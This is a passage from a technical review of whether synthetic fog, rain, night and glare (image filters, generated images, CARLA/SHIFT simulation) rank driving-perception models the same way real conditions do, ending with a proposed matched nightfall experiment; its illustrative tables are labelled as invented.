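There is less evidence for object detection, and it is older. Michaelis and colleagues tested nine detectors on the COCO image collection with all 15 filters. Of the 36 pairs of detectors, 32 ranked in the same order on clear and filtered images. The five detectors with a ResNet-50 feature extractor kept between 49.7% and 50.2% of their accuracy on filtered images, although their other parts differ. These five include Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, two of the three detectors in the SHIFT comparison. With larger feature extractors, Faster R-CNN kept up to 56.6%. Hybrid Task Cascade, which combines a large feature extractor with improved later parts and more training data, kept the most, at 64.7%.

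None of these nine detectors faced real bad weather in the study. For that test, Michaelis and colleagues used a single design, Faster R-CNN, with three kinds of training data: ordinary images, "stylised" images that have the texture of a randomly chosen painting, and both together. The networks in the first three columns trained on Cityscapes, and those in the last two on BDD100K. The scores are AP:

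| Training images | 15 filters, average | Added fog, 300 m | Added fog, 150 m | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Stylised | 14.7 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Both | 17.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

Training on both ordinary and stylised images came first in every test, which supports Michaelis and colleagues' claim that their benchmark reflects robustness to real conditions. The other two methods swapped places, with training on stylised images alone beating ordinary training by 2.5 points under the filters but losing to it by about 5 points in real snow and at night.

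The robustness ranking only partly holds on real roads. Under the filters, training on stylised images preserved the largest share of clear-weather accuracy, followed by training on both stylised and ordinary images, then on ordinary images alone. The order was the same in real snow, but at night stylised training came last, with 70.0% against 71.7% for ordinary training and 75.0% for both.

The reversal in accuracy probably has to do with how severe the conditions were. The filters cut the ordinary detector's accuracy by two thirds, whereas real snow cut it by 15% and night by 28%. Stylised training lowers accuracy on clear images, so it is worthwhile only when conditions are harsh. BDD100K's weather is often mild, and Michaelis and colleagues note that many of its "rainy" images show only a wet road.

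DetecBench, the detection part of the 2025 benchmark, includes enough detectors (61) to test rankings, but only synthetic corruptions. Some of its filters use the distance to objects. Detectors fail almost completely under the fog filter of this type at severity 3, but still achieve reasonable scores under most other filters. The same severity number can therefore mean a mild or an extreme condition, depending on the software.

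*From Filters to VLMs* (2025) found that a ranking reversed between synthetic and real fog, though it ranked ways of preparing an image instead of detectors. In ACDC's real fog, detection accuracy fell from 37.3 mAP on unprocessed images to 35.6 when the images were first passed through a network trained to remove Foggy Cityscapes' synthetic fog. The paper attributes this to synthetic fog being uniform and independent of depth. Foggy Cityscapes does take depth into account, so its constant density is the more plausible cause.

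### Does robustness itself carry over?

The main objection to all these tests comes from research on image classification. According to Loiseau and colleagues' summary, Taori and colleagues (2020) found that robustness to synthetic changes gives little or no robustness to natural ones, and argued for testing on real shifts instead. For example, a model that resists added noise may have learned only to ignore noise.

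Loiseau and colleagues accept this objection for simple filters, and their own fog result supports it. But they argue that image generators are now realistic enough for meaningful tests. The correlations alone don't prove that, because accurate models tend to do well on any images, and the objection is about robustness beyond general accuracy.

Squaring the correlation between real scores and another set of scores gives the share of the variation in real scores that the other set can account for. The clear-weather baseline accounts for at most 18% of the variation in real night scores, while the generated images account for 72%. At least 54 percentage points must come from something that the clear-weather scores don't contain, which is good evidence that the generated images test how well models cope with darkness.

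In fog, clear images already account for 61%. SDXL reaches 79%, so it adds at least 18 points, and physical fog reaches 67%, so it adds at least 6. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reaches 59% and the fog filter 49%, so both may add nothing. The reply therefore holds for night and, with a good generator, probably for fog.

Correlating the models' relative drops would answer the question more directly. Neither Loiseau and colleagues nor Agnihotri and colleagues report these drops, but both studies have the scores needed to calculate them.

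### Has anyone tested the shape of the curve?

A correlation at one severity shows whether two tests rank models alike at that point. It doesn't show whether accuracy falls at the same rate in synthetic and real fog, or whether two models change places at the same density. The studies differ in how many severities they cover:

| Study | Severities in the synthetic images | Severities in the real images |
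|---|---|---|
| Loiseau and colleagues | None, only a word in the prompt | One set per condition |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Level 3 of 5 | One set per condition |
| Michaelis and colleagues | Five levels, three fog densities | Labels such as "snowy" |
| Tremblay and colleagues | Five rainfall rates, 5 to 200 mm per hour | The label "rain" |

None of them compares a synthetic curve with a real one, because the real images lack a measured severity. This matters because the synthetic curves cross. In Michaelis and colleagues' fog results, ordinary training is 0.4 points ahead of stylised training at a visibility of 300 metres and 3.8 points behind at 150 metres. Linear interpolation between the two fog densities puts the crossing at roughly 270 metres.

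Tremblay and colleagues also found that the ranking of models changed as rain increased. They added rain to Cityscapes photographs and tested six segmentation models. ESPNet, a small network built for speed, was among the best three in clear weather, but lost 85% of its accuracy at 200 mm of rain per hour and came last. Six detectors tested on KITTI photographs were less sensitive, losing between about 12% and 30% of their accuracy at the same rainfall rate.

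The paper tests only one model per task on real rain from the nuScenes dataset, so it can't show whether the crossings between models hold there. The segmentation model's score fell from 40.8 to 18.7, though this is based on only 25 labelled images of each kind. For detection, the paper's text reports a fall from 32.5 to 16.3 mAP, while its table reports 24.7 to 11.1. Both are losses of about half.

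That loss is larger than any detector's loss in the synthetic storm on KITTI, but it doesn't mean that the rain in nuScenes was heavier. According to Tremblay and colleagues, the nuScenes photographs show no falling rain, only dark skies and blurred drops on the lens, which the physical method doesn't reproduce. The real and synthetic results therefore can't be treated as points on the same curve.

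Researchers have tried to match synthetic severity levels to real conditions by comparing how the images look. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, keeps a few image statistics within the range found in real photographs at each level of synthetic rain and snow. The paper states that this doesn't test whether robustness rankings carry over to real conditions.

Increasing the strength of an edit can make an image less like the real condition. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026), a study of how models judge street photographs, added glare as a bright light source. Real photographs with glare are darker than clear ones, so each increase in the setting made the edited images less like them. If a degradation curve used this setting as its severity axis, higher values would not correspond to more severe real glare.

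Researchers can record real images at a known severity in a weather chamber. Tremblay and colleagues mention one such dataset, but it covers only four scenes. On an open road, a visibility meter beside the camera would give the β of each foggy image. Researchers could then add fog of the same β to clear photographs of that road, run several models on both sets, and check whether the models' curves cross at the same visibility in both.

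## Why might simulated and real conditions rank models differently?

A missing or badly rendered effect changes the order of models only if it changes some models' scores more than others'. To show this, researchers would have to add or correct the effect, retest several models, and check whether their order moves closer to their order in real conditions. None of the ranking comparisons on SHIFT, filtered photographs or generated images did this, so most of the causes below are plausible but untested.

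*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) separates three kinds of mismatch between datasets. In covariate shift, the images look different, but the same image would still get the same label. In label shift, the mix of objects differs. In concept shift, the labelling rule differs. Rendering errors correspond roughly to covariate shift, differences in traffic to label shift, and differences in annotation rules to concept shift. A comparison of SHIFT with BDD100K can contain all three.

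### The simulated sunset

The steep loss of accuracy when the sun is near the horizon may come partly from the way CARLA dims sunlight. Comments in the source file *Weather.cpp* (2026), from a CARLA version newer than SHIFT, describe an older brightness curve in which sunlight fell from 100,000 lux with the sun 1 degree above the horizon to 5 lux at half a degree below. The comments give about 400 lux for a real sun on the horizon. At the speed of SHIFT's shortest sequences, the simulated drop would take about three frames. SHIFT's version of CARLA may have used a different curve.

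The newer code fades the sun out more slowly, reaching zero at −10 degrees. For a sun altitude a between 1 and −7 degrees, the remaining share of its intensity at 1 degree is

share = 10^(−4 × (1 − a) / 11)

Before atmospheric effects, the share on the newer curve is 0.7% at −5 degrees, where SHIFT's ramp ends. On the older curve, it was already down to 0.005% at −0.5 degrees. Rendering SHIFT's settings again in the newer version could therefore produce a brighter "night".

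Real streets are also fairly light at the sun angles SHIFT uses for night. These range from −2 to −5 degrees, and civil twilight lasts until the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon. If a model copes well with dusk but fails in full darkness, scores from a simulator that skips most of dusk won't reflect its good performance there.

Moving the sun can cause rendering faults too. In one test of the newer version, direct sunlight flickered on and off in 12 of 120 frames while the sun was low. After a sudden change from day to night, one town stayed lit like day for 24 seconds. The programmers removed the flicker and cut the delay to about 6 seconds. Anyone rendering new sequences should check for both faults, because they could cause errors at dusk that would be wrongly blamed on the detector.

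### Exposure, noise and glare at night

A real camera compensates for darkness by lengthening the exposure, which blurs moving objects, or by amplifying the signal, which makes noise more visible. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists grain, automatic exposure, motion blur, lens flare and a glow around bright lights, but no setting that makes the grain stronger as the light fades. The default limits for automatic exposure are 10 and 12. If these are photographic exposure values, where each step doubles the light, the simulated camera can compensate for only a fourfold change in light.

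Noise matters more in the dark because random variation in the number of photons reaching a pixel is larger relative to the signal. If the average is N photons, the typical variation is √N, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. A simulated night without this noise could favour models that depend on fine texture, which is a plausible but untested reason for rankings to differ. The noise filters in common corruptions isolate the effect of noise, but they add it to ordinary photographs instead of dark ones. A better test would be to measure a real camera's noise at several light levels, add it to simulated night frames and score the models again.

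Sources disagree about whether CARLA's images contain motion blur. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes them as clear even at high speed, but the sensor documentation lists motion blur with a default intensity of 0.45. The effect may be too weak to notice, or the study may have used different settings.

Two runs in the same study nearly isolate the effect of glare. Both had clear weather and a stop sign with altered colours, texture and contrast. The sun was at 75 degrees in one run and at −10 degrees, straight ahead, in the other. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes the second position as causing intense glare, although a real sun 10 degrees below the horizon couldn't dazzle a camera. Average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40 in both runs, and it became reliably high only about 8 metres from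 the sign. Either the altered sign caused most of the difficulty or CARLA's glare barely affects these detectors.

Headlights are a more common source of glare at night. According to CARLA's *Python API reference*, vehicle lights are off unless a script turns them on, and some vehicles don't support them yet. With the lights off, the simulated camera gets no glare from oncoming headlights. Detectors also can't use the lamps that make a dark car visible on a real road, which would penalise models that are able to use them. This effect is also untested, but a researcher could check it by rendering the same drive with the lights on and off.

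### Water on the lens, spray and wet roads

The stop sign study describes the precipitation setting as producing puddles, falling rain and droplets on the camera, but CARLA's documentation lists rain, puddles and road wetness as separate settings. The study doesn't list puddles or wetness among the settings it varied, so its roads may have stayed dry even in heavy rain. SHIFT's recipe raises the puddle setting but doesn't include wetness, so the road between the puddles may look too dry.

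The puddles also always form in the same places. SHIFT has only eight locations, so many frames must show the same patches of water, and a segmentation model that handles those patches badly loses points each time. Real wet roads reflect headlights and shop windows in long streaks. A simulator that makes these reflections too weak would favour segmentation models that rely on the road's colour and texture. Researchers could test these effects by replaying one drive with only the wetness or puddle setting changed.

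CARLA has no weather setting for the spray that tyres throw up. Spray hides the lower part of the vehicle in front, including its wheels and the edge where it meets the road. Leaving it out would favour detectors that depend on those parts.

Water on the lens is a better-supported explanation. In *Worsening Perception*, a detector lost far more accuracy with heavy drops than with light or moderate ones, though only one detector was tested and the images also differed in other ways. The current version of CARLA can overlay a rain effect on the image as a lens pass (*Weather.h*), but the code doesn't show how closely this resembles real drops. Running several models on images from two side-by-side cameras, one with a dry lens and one with a wet lens, would isolate the effect of the drops and show whether they change the models' ranking.

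### Fog that begins 20 metres away

CARLA's fog can thin with height, but its settings can't create separate fog banks along a road. Real fog can thicken within a few car lengths, so a distant car may be clearer than a nearer one. Uniform fog would favour models that use contrast to judge distance.

SHIFT's densest fog also begins 20 metres from the camera, while real fog begins at the lens. In real fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the transmission formula leaves an object 20 metres away with

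e^(−0.06 × 20) = 30%

of its contrast. In SHIFT, fog wouldn't dim the same object at all. This favours models that struggle with low contrast at close range, where a missed pedestrian is most dangerous.

The stop sign study isolates the effect of CARLA's fog density fairly well, because it tests every fog level in 81 combinations of the other settings for each degree of obstruction. YOLOv8's loss of confidence in thicker fog is therefore an effect of the simulated fog, but the test can't show whether real fog has the same effect.

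To test whether the missing variation affects rankings, one could render uniform and patchy fog with the same average density, much like the control in the drone study, and compare how models rank in each.

### Repeated objects and unchanged traffic

Simulated streets reuse a limited set of cars, people, buildings and surface textures. A small detector trained on these images can memorise the car models and recognise them in fog from a few remaining edges. Large pre-trained models may have an advantage with unusual vehicles, but a test without such vehicles wouldn't measure it. Testing on some vehicle models and one town held back from training would show how much the ranking depends on familiar objects. This explanation is also plausible but untested.

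Muralidhara and colleagues' small networks identified which of five conditions a SHIFT image showed 77% of the time, but separated the two real datasets perfectly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because choosing from five options is harder than from two. Still, the gap is a reason not to match real and simulated weather by general appearance, since differences in country, camera or rendering could outweigh the weather.

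CARLA's weather also doesn't affect how vehicles move or any sensor except the colour camera. Cars don't slow down in rain unless a script makes them, and lidar measurements stay clear in fog unless the programmer adjusts the sensor. Models that combine cameras with lidar would therefore look more robust than they are.

The number of road users matters even if each one looks realistic. SHIFT draws its traffic independently of the weather, but real rain may keep pedestrians and cyclists at home. The following numbers are invented:

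| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pedestrians found | 60% | 45% |
| False pedestrian boxes in the test set | 30 | 5 |
| Precision with 100 pedestrians | 67% | 90% |
| Precision with 20 pedestrians | 29% | 64% |

Having fewer pedestrians in a scene can lower a detector's average precision even if the detector is no worse at seeing people. Precision falls further for detectors that produce more false boxes, which can change how models rank. Researchers can test for this by removing traffic from simulated drives until the counts match those in real rain.

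### Labels for objects nobody can see

CARLA labels each object according to the folder that holds its 3D model, whether or not the object is visible. With a visibility of 50 metres, a car 100 metres away keeps only 0.25% of its contrast. A human annotator would probably leave the car unlabelled, but a dataset with automatic labels could include it, and a model that failed to detect it would then be marked as missing it.

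Such objects make the simulated loss larger than the real one. If no detector can find them, they lower every model's recall by the same proportion and shouldn't change the ranking much. But a model that guesses from context could still gain an advantage by predicting cars where they usually appear on the road. Scoring the same frames with and without objects below a contrast limit would separate this effect from that of the fog itself.

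Rankings can also differ because simulated and real datasets define classes differently. CARLA has separate tags for road markings and general ground surfaces, and its tag numbers changed between versions 0.9.13 and 0.9.14. Researchers have to convert these tags to Cityscapes classes before comparing models. A wrong conversion would penalise models that follow the real dataset's labelling rules, in any weather.

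### Real recordings of gradual change

*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* points out that few image collections have precise weather labels. The recordings closest to a gradual change each lack something needed for a degradation curve.

The Nighttime Driving (Dai and Van Gool, 2018) and Dark Zurich (2019) datasets include twilight images, which researchers use as an intermediate step when adapting a model from day to night. Dai and Van Gool labeled the twilight images with a daytime model, then used those labels to train a model for night. Scoring another model against such labels would measure its agreement with the daytime model, not its accuracy.

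Weather chambers offer better control, and the chamber dataset that Tremblay and colleagues mention has exact depth measurements, but these can't replace object labels. Oxford RobotCar instead contains many drives along one route over more than a year.

| Recording | Size | Labels | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nighttime Driving | About 35,000 images from day to night | 50 night images with pixel labels | Stage of twilight |
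| Dark Zurich | About 8,400 training images, 2,900 of them from twilight | 201 separate night images with pixel labels | Day, twilight or night |
| Weather chamber | Four staged street scenes | Depth | Measured visibility, about 20 to 100 m |
| Oxford RobotCar | Over 100 drives on a 10 km route | No object labels in the original release | Weather tags, no measured visibility |

The 2026 stop sign study adds two real drives, both with a person partly hiding the sign, but it doesn't vary the weather. In the slower drive, average confidence rose above 0.75 at about 28 metres from the sign, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres before recovering. Brief failures like this also appear in the simulated runs, but two drives can't show whether weather would make them more common.

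### A matched test at nightfall

Keeping the camera still may be the least work way to measure a model's degradation curve on real, labelled images. Researchers could park a car facing a street with other parked cars and record from late afternoon until dark. Annotators would label the parked cars, road, buildings and sky once, in daylight, and exclude anything that moves. The same labels would apply to every later frame. At ACDC's rate of 3.3 hours per image, labelling one image at each of 20 sites would take 66 hours.

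At 48 degrees north near an equinox, the sun sinks about 10 degrees an hour around sunset, so about two hours of one clear evening would cover the range from 10 degrees above the horizon to 10 below.

In CARLA, the researchers would place similar cars at the same distances, match the camera's height and field of view, and render a frame for each degree of sun altitude. They would run about ten frozen detectors, trained on real clear days, on both the real and simulated images. At each step, they would compute each model's relative drop from its daylight score and compare how each of the 45 pairs of models ranks in the two sets.

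These invented mAP scores show two of the models:

| Sun altitude | A, simulated | B, simulated | A, real | B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 50 | 44 | 60 | 54 |
| 0° | 46 | 41 | 57 | 52 |
| −4° | 20 | 24 | 48 | 46 |
| −8° | 18 | 22 | 26 | 32 |

Linear interpolation puts the point where B overtakes A at −2.2 degrees in the simulator and −5 degrees on the real street. For about 17 minutes of that evening, the simulator would rank B higher while A was still better on the real street. A test with only the first and last rows would miss this, because the simulator ranks both models correctly there.

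Placing a grey card in both the real and simulated scenes would help explain the gap. Researchers could then plot each model's performance against the card's brightness, as a share of its daylight value, as well as against sun angle. If the models' curves cross at the same brightness in both settings, the simulator affects the models realistically but gets dark at the wrong sun angle. If the curves still cross at different points, researchers could add measured camera noise, realistic exposure and street lighting to the simulation one at a time. An effect that brings the simulated curves closer to the real ones would be a likely cause of the mismatch.

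If the gap between two models varies across twenty sites with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the average gap is 6 / √20, or about 1.3 points. The 2-point gap at −4 degrees in the example would therefore be too small to establish which model is better. Resampling whole sites would show how uncertain the crossing point is.

The same set-up works for fog if visibility is measured. But a parked camera filming parked cars can't be used to test the effects of motion blur or spray, or how well models detect pedestrians. Testing these would require labelled drives at each measured level of light or visibility.
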